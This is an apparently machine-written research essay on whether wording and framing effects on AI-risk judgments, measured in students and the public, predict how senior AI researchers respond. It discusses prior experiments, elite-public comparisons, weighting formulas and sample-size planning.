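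Respondents also reported their prior familiarity only after the event, which may have skewed their answers. Someone who had just heard several arguments for the first time might realise how little she had known and tick "a little", while someone who heard nothing new might tick "a great deal". Their answers would then partly reflect how much they had learned at the event, making the link between familiarity and small shifts look stronger than it was. Asking beforehand would have avoided this.

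The apparent reversal among experts is too small to interpret. Only two of the ten lowered their estimates, each by about one range, and without those changes the group's mean shift would have been zero. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate the counterarguments, but they accept that the evidence for a downward trend is weak. Participants also placed themselves at "expert level" based on how much they had heard about AI risk, so we don't know whether any of the ten could train a neural network.

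Soares wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the paper, so he had an interest in the event looking persuasive. The finding about familiarity is less of a concern because it isn't especially flattering to him that the people who claimed to know the arguments best changed their answers least. His role matters more for the overall rise, which also depends on a self-selected audience. Before anyone spoke, the median answer was already in the 40–60% range, compared with a median of 5% when Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers a similar question.

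The study's only comparison by profession found no significant difference on any measure between the 25 people at universities and the 64 others. This is a poor test of technical expertise, because the university group included undergraduates, staff and academics of any subject. The sample was also small, so the groups' mean shifts would have to differ by about two-thirds of a standard deviation for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing people in scientific and non-scientific jobs would have been a better test, but still not a very good one.

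### Experiments on the public

Expertise can shrink a framing effect only if lay people show one, and some changes of wording may have almost no effect on them. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems. One version described the systems in human terms, with a sentence about how models "think and make the decisions they do". The other kept the substance but referred to "the mechanisms behind them". This is close to equivalence framing, though some edits also attributed the actions to companies.

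Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading, and the researchers compared the changes in the two groups. They calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Across both technologies, the data favoured the wording having no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including loss of human control and AI's overall effect on society, and were inconclusive on the other. The researchers don't claim that the effect is exactly zero, and years of reading about machines that "think" could still change people's views in ways that a single session does not.

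Another 97 people read articles that warned of catastrophic risks from AI. Afterward, they had a less positive view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. The change in views of AI's effect on society supports this fairly well, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000. The safety testing result is less secure because the survey asked everyone one set of questions on that topic before the articles and a different set after, so the change in answers may have come from the change in questions. Comparing two groups who answered the same questions would avoid this problem, but this result compares one group with itself. Although the articles were about catastrophe, the evidence on whether they made people expect a loss of human control was inconclusive.

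Emphasis frames have shown small effects. In March 2020, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues tested two sentences on a representative sample of 1,936 Americans (*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, 2021). One said that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, and the other said that it "could spell the end of humanity". People who read the first supported AI slightly more than people who read the second (*d* = 0.17), but neither group differed significantly from people who read neither. An experiment on AI researchers would need about 540 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

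A German study is the most useful of these because it tested whether knowing about AI makes people less susceptible to framing. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) gave 862 adults an article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors did. One version stressed progress and the other risk. The progress version raised trust in AI by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.69), roughly a third of a standard deviation.

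That figure applies only when the article described the chatbot neutrally. For readers who saw it described as warm and empathetic or as precise and objective, the study's estimates imply that the framing effect almost disappeared, at +0.03 and −0.05 points. The average effect over all three descriptions is about 0.14 points. In a second experiment, 868 people read a framed article about AI and labour shortages and then used a chatbot to learn about a different subject. The frame had no significant direct effect on their opinion of the chatbot.

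Silva Luna and colleagues predicted that people with more "AI competence" would respond differently to the frames, but neither experiment detected a difference. In the first, each extra point of competence changed the framing effect on trust by an estimated 0.00 points (confidence interval −0.15 to 0.14). The estimate is fairly precise, but the interval still includes a reduction of about a third of the 0.43-point effect for each point of competence.

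The competence index is also a poor measure of technical expertise. It averages people's attitudes towards AI, their self-reported AI literacy and how often they use it, so an enthusiast who chats with an assistant every day could score higher than a sceptical engineer. The attitudes probably explain much of why high scorers trusted AI more whichever article they read. Still, the result suggests that general comfort with AI gives little protection against emphasis frames. The study didn't measure whether people already knew the article's arguments, which is what mattered at Harvard.

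Comparisons of experts with the public usually measure how worried people are, not how much a message changes their minds. In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public about 71 things AI might do. The experts saw less risk and more benefit. They also gave risk only a third as much weight as benefit in their overall judgments, while the public gave it half as much. If those weights carry over to new messages, an article that raised everyone's sense of risk equally could lower experts' overall opinion of AI less, making them look resistant to the framing.

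No randomized experiment appears to have given AI researchers and lay people the same arguments about catastrophic risk and compared how far each group moved. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes the closest experiment, which was on a different subject. AI researchers and members of the American public said how far they would support a technology company's project to build an AI that they believed had subjective experience. Both groups were given the same three conditions, which varied what they read about safeguards. The analysis compared responses across both groups and all three conditions, as a test of whether expertise changes framing effects would need to do. But safeguards are a good reason to support a project, so a stronger response to them would not show that a group was more susceptible to framing.

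### Technical skill or familiarity?

Topic familiarity fits these results better than technical expertise does, mainly because people in the Harvard audience changed their minds less the more they had already heard about the topic. Perfectly rational listeners would do the same. Shifts in that audience did not differ between academics and others. The survey didn't measure technical skill, so neither finding is much evidence about its effect.

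Field's experiment seems to suggest the opposite, but its sample is too small to establish a real conflict. Most of the participants were technically trained but knew little about some of the main ideas in AI safety, so they should have been easy to persuade if familiarity is what keeps people's views stable. If the Harvard estimates had a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points, the newcomers' 12-point shift was between 0.4 and 0.5 standard deviations, and it came after an hour-long event. Field's experiment might well have missed an effect of that size, and a five-minute reading would probably produce a smaller one.

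A larger version of the same experiment could separate the two explanations, because Field's questionnaire already covers machine learning terms and AI safety terms separately. If technical skill makes people's views more stable, participants who know empirical risk minimization (a standard idea in machine learning) should change their minds less than those who don't, whatever they know about AI safety. If the stability comes from familiarity with AI safety instead, engineers who have never heard of instrumental convergence should change their minds about as much as other newcomers.

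Suppose a reading shifts researchers who don't know the arguments by 0.23 standard deviations, as the headlines seem to have shifted the public. If half the sample already knows the arguments, and earlier answers again correlate at 0.8 with later ones, a study would need about 850 researchers to detect that familiarity removes the effect completely. It would need about 3,400 to detect that familiarity halves the effect, which is more than the 2,778 who answered the 2023 Expert Survey. Even with a sample that large, researchers who know the arguments might differ in other ways, such as having been more interested in the subject to begin with. An experimenter could avoid this problem by choosing researchers who don't know the arguments, explaining the arguments to a random half, and giving everyone the same reading a few months later.

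## Can results from students and the public predict how senior researchers respond?

Senior AI researchers are few and busy, so most evidence on how wording affects risk judgments will continue to come from students and the public. Those results probably predict which way a frame will shift researchers' judgments, but they predict the size of the shift less reliably, especially when researchers already know what the frame stresses.

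### When student samples mislead

In 1986 the psychologist Sears warned that social psychology had based its view of human nature on studies of college sophomores. Druckman and Kam (2009), in *Students as Experimental Participants*, argue that critics have repeated this complaint too readily. They say a critic should have to name a trait that changes the effect being studied and show that students differ from the target group in that trait.

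If a treatment has the same effect on everyone, any sample will give the right answer on average. Problems start when the effect depends on a trait. Druckman and Kam use the example of how settled a person's opinion is, which they call *Z* and measure from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). They suppose that a persuasive message has this effect:

effect = 5 − 5 × *Z*

They then simulated experiments on three groups of 200 people. In a "student" group, where 90% had *Z* = 0 and 10% had *Z* = 1, the average effect was 4.5. It was 2.5 in a group resembling the general population and 0.5 in a group of political activists, 90% of whom had completely settled opinions. The average effect was nine times as large among students as among activists, even though a student with a settled opinion resists the message just as well as an activist with one.

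Researchers can solve this problem by measuring *Z* and estimating the effect at each level. When Druckman and Kam did this, the estimates from all three groups matched the correct formula on average, even though only 20 of the 200 simulated students had settled opinions.

A single experiment could still be far off, as Druckman and Kam acknowledge. With about 10 of those 20 students in each version, the difference between the effects on settled and unsettled students has a standard error of √(2/90 + 2/10), or about 0.47 standard deviations, which is nearly as large as a typical framing effect. A student sample therefore needs many people with the relevant trait.

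Students also differ from other adults less than critics might expect. In 2005 Kam gave students a test of political awareness from a national election survey. They scored 0.34 on average, compared with 0.27 for the national sample. This gave her some grounds for generalising from her experiment on party cues. For AI risk, familiarity with the topic is more likely to be the relevant trait, and students and senior researchers probably differ much more in how familiar they are.

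Basil, in *Student Samples in Research*, warns against using students to describe a whole population but sees more value in using them to test a clear theoretical mechanism. A survey of undergraduates can't show what share of AI researchers fear extinction, but it might show whether "misses 5%" sounds worse to researchers than "catches 95%", if that difference comes from a mental process that both groups share.

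### Similar effects in different samples

Effects often carry over between groups of lay people. *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples* (Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix, 2018) compared 27 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans with repeats on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, using 101,745 responses in total. The researchers split each sample by age, education, gender, race, ideology and party, and compared the effect on each subgroup in the two versions of the study.

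Of 393 such comparisons, 59 (15%) showed a significant difference, compared with about 20 expected by chance alone. No subgroup showed significant effects in opposite directions in the national sample and on Mechanical Turk. Within each experiment, most subgroups' effects were close to the overall average, so the different mixes of people in the two samples made little difference.

Coppock and colleagues conclude that effects in standard survey experiments vary little from person to person. *Treatment interactions can be hard to estimate from data* (2019), a blog post responding to a summary of their findings, objects to calling such variation "rare", arguing that all treatment effects vary and that the useful question is how much. Coppock and colleagues acknowledge that their subgroups were fairly small and that unmeasured traits could matter.

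Those unmeasured traits include technical expertise and prior exposure to a message. The highest education category in the data was graduate school, which groups a doctorate in machine learning with a master's degree in music, and the data didn't record how much participants knew about an experiment's subject. The study is good evidence that a young Democrat and an older Republican respond similarly to many messages, but it doesn't test whether having heard a message many times changes how someone responds to it.

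### Politicians and the public

Political scientists have come closer to testing whether expertise matters by running the same experiments on elites and ordinary citizens. In 2022 Joshua Kertzer collected 162 such comparisons from 26 studies, whose elite participants included current and former politicians, civil servants and military officers. The size of the effect differed significantly between the two groups in 39 comparisons. After he corrected for the number of tests, it differed significantly in 19, which left 88% of comparisons with no significant difference.

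Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, question that conclusion because many of the treatments had no detectable effect on either group. If a message affects neither group, their reactions will look the same, but we can't infer from this how they would respond to a message that worked.

Guntermann and Lenz removed 23 comparisons that were not real tests, such as placebos, and combined similar results from the same study, which left 90. They then looked separately at treatments that had an effect.

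| Comparisons | Elites and public differ significantly, after correction |
|---|---|
| Kertzer's original 162 | 12% |
| The 90 that remained | 23% |
| The 28 with a significant effect on the public | 43% |
| The 30 with a significant effect on elites | 63% |
| Significant effect on both groups | 63% |
| Significant effect on neither group | 7% |

This is a strong objection to reading the 88% as evidence that elites and the public respond alike. But the 63% probably overstates how often they differ. A small sample of politicians is more likely to show a significant effect when chance has exaggerated that effect, which also exaggerates the gap with the public. Larger studies are also more likely to detect both effects and gaps, so selecting studies that found effects tends to select those better able to detect gaps.

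Neither percentage shows that elites are more resistant, because both include gaps regardless of which group moved further. In one of the clearest differences, ordinary people thought that voters would reject a candidate who supported political violence, while politicians thought, if anything, that supporting it might help the candidate.

Elites and the public seem to have responded more similarly in experiments on well-established psychological biases, the kind closest to framing. Guntermann and Lenz also analysed the data without these experiments, and subtracting those figures from the full results shows that the two groups differed in 5 of the 24 comparisons about biases (21%) and 27 of the other 66 (41%), before correction for multiple tests. That would fit the idea that framing affects both groups alike, but chance could explain the gap (*p* = about 0.08), and some of the experiments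 on biases may have affected neither group.

A later experiment did find a treatment effect. In *Elite-Public Gaps on Salient Foreign Policy Issues*, Peez asked 253 staff members of the US executive branch and 1,004 members of the public whether America should increase its sanctions on Russia. Some people in each group, chosen at random, first learned that 80% of the public supported an increase. This raised support by 15.6 percentage points among the public (from 54.8%) and by 8.3 points among the staff (from 68.0%).

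The staff's shift was also smaller in log-odds, about 0.4 compared with 0.7 for the public. If Peez divided each sample evenly, however, the 7.3-point gap between the shifts has a standard error of about 6.4 points, so chance could easily have produced it. The gaps between the groups also shrank when Peez compared the staff with demographically similar members of the public. And staff members may already have seen the polls, in which case they learned less from the treatment.

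Politicians' answers to general questions may not reliably predict how they respond in particular cases. *Use My Words against Me* reports five experiments with about 300 American state legislators, 900 local policymakers and 1,800 members of the public. Politicians supported the rights of political minorities more than the public did when the questions were abstract, but only about as much as the public when respecting those rights would disadvantage their own party. Asking AI researchers whether wording influences them could mislead in the same way, since it is easy to endorse a principle when you have nothing to lose by it.

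Like senior AI researchers, many politicians and officials have held responsible jobs for decades, and some have public positions to defend, but politicians are mostly generalists. Kertzer attributed much of the gap between elites and the public to ordinary differences such as age, education and income. Survey researchers can adjust for those differences by finding similar people among the public, but they can't find a match there for someone with ten years' experience of training language models.

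Doctors, accountants and philosophers are therefore better stand-ins for technical skill, and in the largest direct comparisons, equivalence frames affected them about as much as they affected the comparison groups. The political studies are more useful for predicting the effects of seniority, particularly among laboratory heads and researchers who advise governments.

### How to transport an effect

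A difference between two groups doesn't have to mean that similar people in them respond differently. It can arise because the groups contain different mixes of people. Transporting an effect means measuring it at each level of a relevant trait in one population, then weighting the results by how common each level is in another. If *x* is the trait, then

target effect = Σₓ effect(*x*) × share of *x* in the target group

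where Σₓ means adding up over all levels of *x*. Suppose an article about loss of control raises estimates of catastrophe by the following amounts, depending on how familiar readers are with the topic:

| Topic familiarity | Assumed effect | Share of the public | Share of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 points | 60% | 20% |
| Moderate | 10 points | 30% | 40% |
| High | 3 points | 10% | 40% |

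The two averages are:

- Public: 0.6 × 12 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 = 10.5 points
- Researchers: 0.2 × 12 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.6 points

In this example, the framing effect is 28% smaller among researchers, but technical skill does not reduce it. Framing shifts the judgments of newcomers by 12 points, whether or not they can train a neural network.

The assumed effects match the average shifts at the Harvard event, although those came from a talk rather than a randomly assigned frame. The researchers' shares are realistic. In the 2023 Expert Survey, about 23% of those who answered the question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and 41% had thought a lot. The public's shares are a guess.

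Even if the formula is right, the prediction can be imprecise because it depends most on the people who are rarest in the public sample. Suppose an experimenter shows each of two versions to 1,000 members of the public, whose answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. Only 100 readers of each version are highly familiar with the topic, but the effect on them gets 40% of the weight in the prediction for researchers. The 95% confidence interval around the predicted 7.6 points then runs from about 4 to 11 points. An experiment on 2,000 people would therefore leave it unclear whether to expect researchers to respond much less than the public or about as much.

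The formula also assumes that lay people and researchers at the same level of familiarity are equally affected by framing. Whether this holds depends partly on how people judge their own familiarity. A programmer who has read five essays on AI risk might call herself highly familiar if her friends have read none, but only slightly familiar if her coworkers write such essays. If researchers rate themselves by a stricter standard than lay people do, many of those in the "moderate" row belong in the "high" row by lay standards, and the true effect on them would be smaller than 7.6 points.

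No formula can predict the average effect among researchers if nobody in the public sample has the trait that matters. Suppose that half of all researchers have enough experience of training large models to respond differently from everyone else. A public survey includes essentially no such people, so it provides no value of effect(*x*) for them. If the other half respond by 7.6 points on average, they contribute 3.8 points to the total. The experienced half could contribute between 0 points, if framing doesn't affect them, and 6 points, if they all respond like newcomers. The prediction is therefore between 3.8 and 9.8 points, and a larger public sample wouldn't narrow that range.

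An analyst could, for example, measure the framing effect in people who have taken one, two and three programming courses, and extrapolate to professionals. The estimate would depend on the analyst's assumption about how the trend continues beyond the data. The effect might not shrink until someone has used the skills daily for years, or it might shrink after the first course and no further.

### Direction, order and size

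An organisation that tests its messages on the public might want to predict whether a frame will raise or lower researchers' estimates, which of several messages will move researchers most, or how many points their estimates will move. Each prediction needs more information than the one before, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

The direction of a framing effect is the safest thing to predict from students and the public. Coppock and colleagues found no significant reversals in 393 comparisons, and poll results moved both of Peez's groups in the same direction. Equivalence frames also moved most professionals in the same direction as lay people, even when the professionals' training should have helped them resist the frame. The prediction is less safe for an emphasis frame that pushes opposing camps of researchers in different directions, because its average effect on researchers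 could then have the opposite sign to its average effect on the public.

Some evidence suggests that one sample's results can predict the order of effects in another, but mainly when the effects differ widely in size. In the study by Coppock and colleagues, treatments that had large effects on a subgroup in one sample tended to have large effects on the same subgroup in the other. Those treatments came from unrelated experiments in fields from public health to business. Three warnings about AI written by the same organisation would probably have much more similar effects.

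When two messages have similar effects, chance alone can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose one message truly moves people 0.1 standard deviations further than another. If 100 people read each, the weaker message will appear stronger about 24% of the time. With 500 readers each, this falls to about 6%.

The ranking of messages by effect size can also differ between the public and researchers. Suppose the article about loss of control is compared with a technical report whose effects grow with familiarity, at 7, 8 and 9 points for low, moderate and high. Among the public, the article has the larger effect, at 10.5 points compared with 7.5 for the report. Among researchers, the report has the larger effect, at 8.2 points compared with 7.6, because they already know the article's argument and are better able to see why the report matters. Both messages move both groups in the same direction,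 so someone could correctly predict the direction of researchers' responses and still miss the change in ranking.

People's opinions about which message will work seem to be of little help, even when different groups agree. In *Shared Theories of Persuasion*, Rasmussen asked citizens and politicians in Denmark and the United Kingdom which of two political arguments would be more persuasive. In the preliminary results, both groups favoured factual and moral arguments over emotional ones. When Rasmussen tested the arguments, they changed policy views on average, but no feature of a message reliably made it more persuasive.

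The size of a framing effect is the hardest thing to predict. Studies of accountants and philosophers suggest that lay results have been a fairly good guide for equivalence frames. The effect of arguments and emphasis frames probably depends much more on what each person has already heard, so unadjusted lay results will tend to overestimate it for well-read researchers.

The setting can also change the size of a framing effect, even within one group. Druckman and Kam describe work by Arceneaux and Johnson in which political messages had much weaker effects once people could choose whether to receive them. Survey participants have to read what the experimenter shows them, but a senior researcher who comes across an article on AI risk can stop after the headline. Even a perfect prediction of her survey answers might therefore overstate how much the same article would change her opinion in ordinary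 life.

### A study that could settle the question

The most direct test would give senior researchers and the public the same two versions of a question at the same time. With *n* people in each of the four combinations of group and version, the difference between the two groups' framing effects has a standard error of 2/√*n* standard deviations. As with Field's experiment, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.8 standard errors.

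Suppose the frame moves the public by 0.4 standard deviations and experts by 0.2. To detect that difference, 2.8 × 2/√*n* has to equal 0.2, which gives *n* = 784 people per version in each group, or 3,136 in all. Lay people are much easier to recruit, so the public sample could be large enough to add almost nothing to the error. The study would then need about 392 experts per version, or 784 altogether. An ordinary online panel could supply 5,000 lay people per version, and with 392 experts per version the smallest detectable difference would be 0.21 instead of 0.20.

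The table shows how many people it takes to detect that a framing effect is half as large among experts as among the public. That number depends heavily on the size of the effect among the public.

| Effect on the public (standard deviations) | People per cell, equal groups | Experts per version, very large public sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 (Kühberger's average for risky decisions) | 464 | 232 |
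| 0.40 | 784 | 392 |
| 0.30 | 1,394 | 697 |
| 0.17 (the "end of humanity" sentence) | 4,341 | 2,171 |

An experimenter should therefore test several frames on the public first and use one with a clear effect. This also avoids the problem that Guntermann and Lenz found in Kertzer's data. But the frame that does best in a small pilot usually owes some of its measured effect to chance. If it seemed to move people by 0.4 standard deviations but actually moves them by 0.3, a study with 392 experts per version will be too small. The experimenter can check for this cheaply by repeating the winning frame on a new lay sample before recruiting any experts.

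A difference between experts and the public could matter even if it takes a huge sample to detect. Coppock and colleagues suggest that such a difference can't be large, which is true in absolute terms, but halving the influence of wording would matter a good deal to anyone who relies on expert estimates. Detecting the 0.4 effect on the public takes only 98 people per version, or 196 in all, while showing that experts respond half as much takes 16 times as many with equal groups. If experts were completely immune, 98 of them per version would be enough to detect the difference, given a very large public sample.

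The study should also check that participants read and understood the treatment. Guntermann and Lenz found such a check for only 13 of the 139 treatment effects they kept. After the main question, the experimenter could ask what the text had said about the monitor or the risk. If researchers showed no framing effect but couldn't remember the text, they most likely skimmed it.

Part of the study already exists, because the 2023 Expert Survey gave each of its two timing formats, years and probabilities, to more than 800 researchers. Comparing groups of that size with a very large public sample could reveal a difference in framing effects of about 0.14 standard deviations. Analysts would first have to convert both types of answer to one scale, and the public would be answering years after the researchers. AI Impacts could avoid that delay if it uses the same two formats in its next wave and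 gives them to a public panel in the same weeks.

### Recruiting senior researchers

A study would have to invite about 5,200 researchers to get 784 answers if 15% responded, as in the Expert Survey. It would have to invite about 18,000 if only roughly 4% of those invited reached the final data, as in the London survey. Judging by the Expert Survey, only about 10% of researchers with more than 1,000 citations would answer, so getting 784 answers from this senior group would take about 7,600 invitations.

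As in the Expert Survey, a low response rate would limit which researchers the result describes. If those who like to argue about AI risk are the most likely to answer, the sample will be more familiar with the topic than the profession is, and may show a smaller framing effect than the profession would. The experimenter could measure familiarity, estimate the effect at each level and reweight with the transport formula, if another source gives the true share of researchers at each level. Researchers who ignore every survey may also differ in ways that no questionnaire has recorded.

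Doctoral students in machine learning could help to predict how senior researchers respond. They have technical training that almost nobody in a public sample has, and there are many of them. Comparing them with equally familiar lay people would show the effect of that training, while a comparison with professors would show whether seniority adds anything. If training makes no difference, the remaining uncertainty is about seniority, and a smaller sample of senior researchers could at least rule out a very large effect.

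Results from students and the public are least reliable for predicting how the most senior researchers respond. If the framing effect fell from 0.36 standard deviations among people with two years in the field to 0.30 among those with eight, a straight-line decline would give 0.13 at 25 years, while a decline that leveled off after eight years would give 0.30. Data from junior researchers alone can't distinguish between these possibilities. In the conference-fee experiment, junior economists responded to the framing and senior ones did not. That result was fragile, but it is still a reason to recruit some senior researchers directly.

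### Opinions that change during a study

Any study that takes months to recruit experts has to allow for opinions changing in the meantime. Druckman asked people about a proposed casino that was already being publicly debated. Telling attentive people about its economic benefits made no significant difference to their opinions, probably because they had already heard about them. An experimenter who didn't know about the debate could have concluded that economic arguments don't work.

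The same thing could happen with a frame about AI. Suppose it moves the public by 10 points in January 2026, but by October similar stories have become so common that it moves them by only 6. If the experimenter tests the public in January but takes until October to recruit researchers, who also move 6 points, expertise will seem to reduce the effect by 40%. But the two groups would have responded equally if she had tested them in the same month.

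Testing both groups at once removes that error, but if both have already heard the message, it may affect neither group, as in many of Kertzer's comparisons. An experimenter can reduce this risk by using an equivalence frame about an invented system, because readers can't have seen its numbers in the news. She could also add new members of the public every month while recruitment continues, so that each researcher's answer can be compared with lay answers from the same few weeks.
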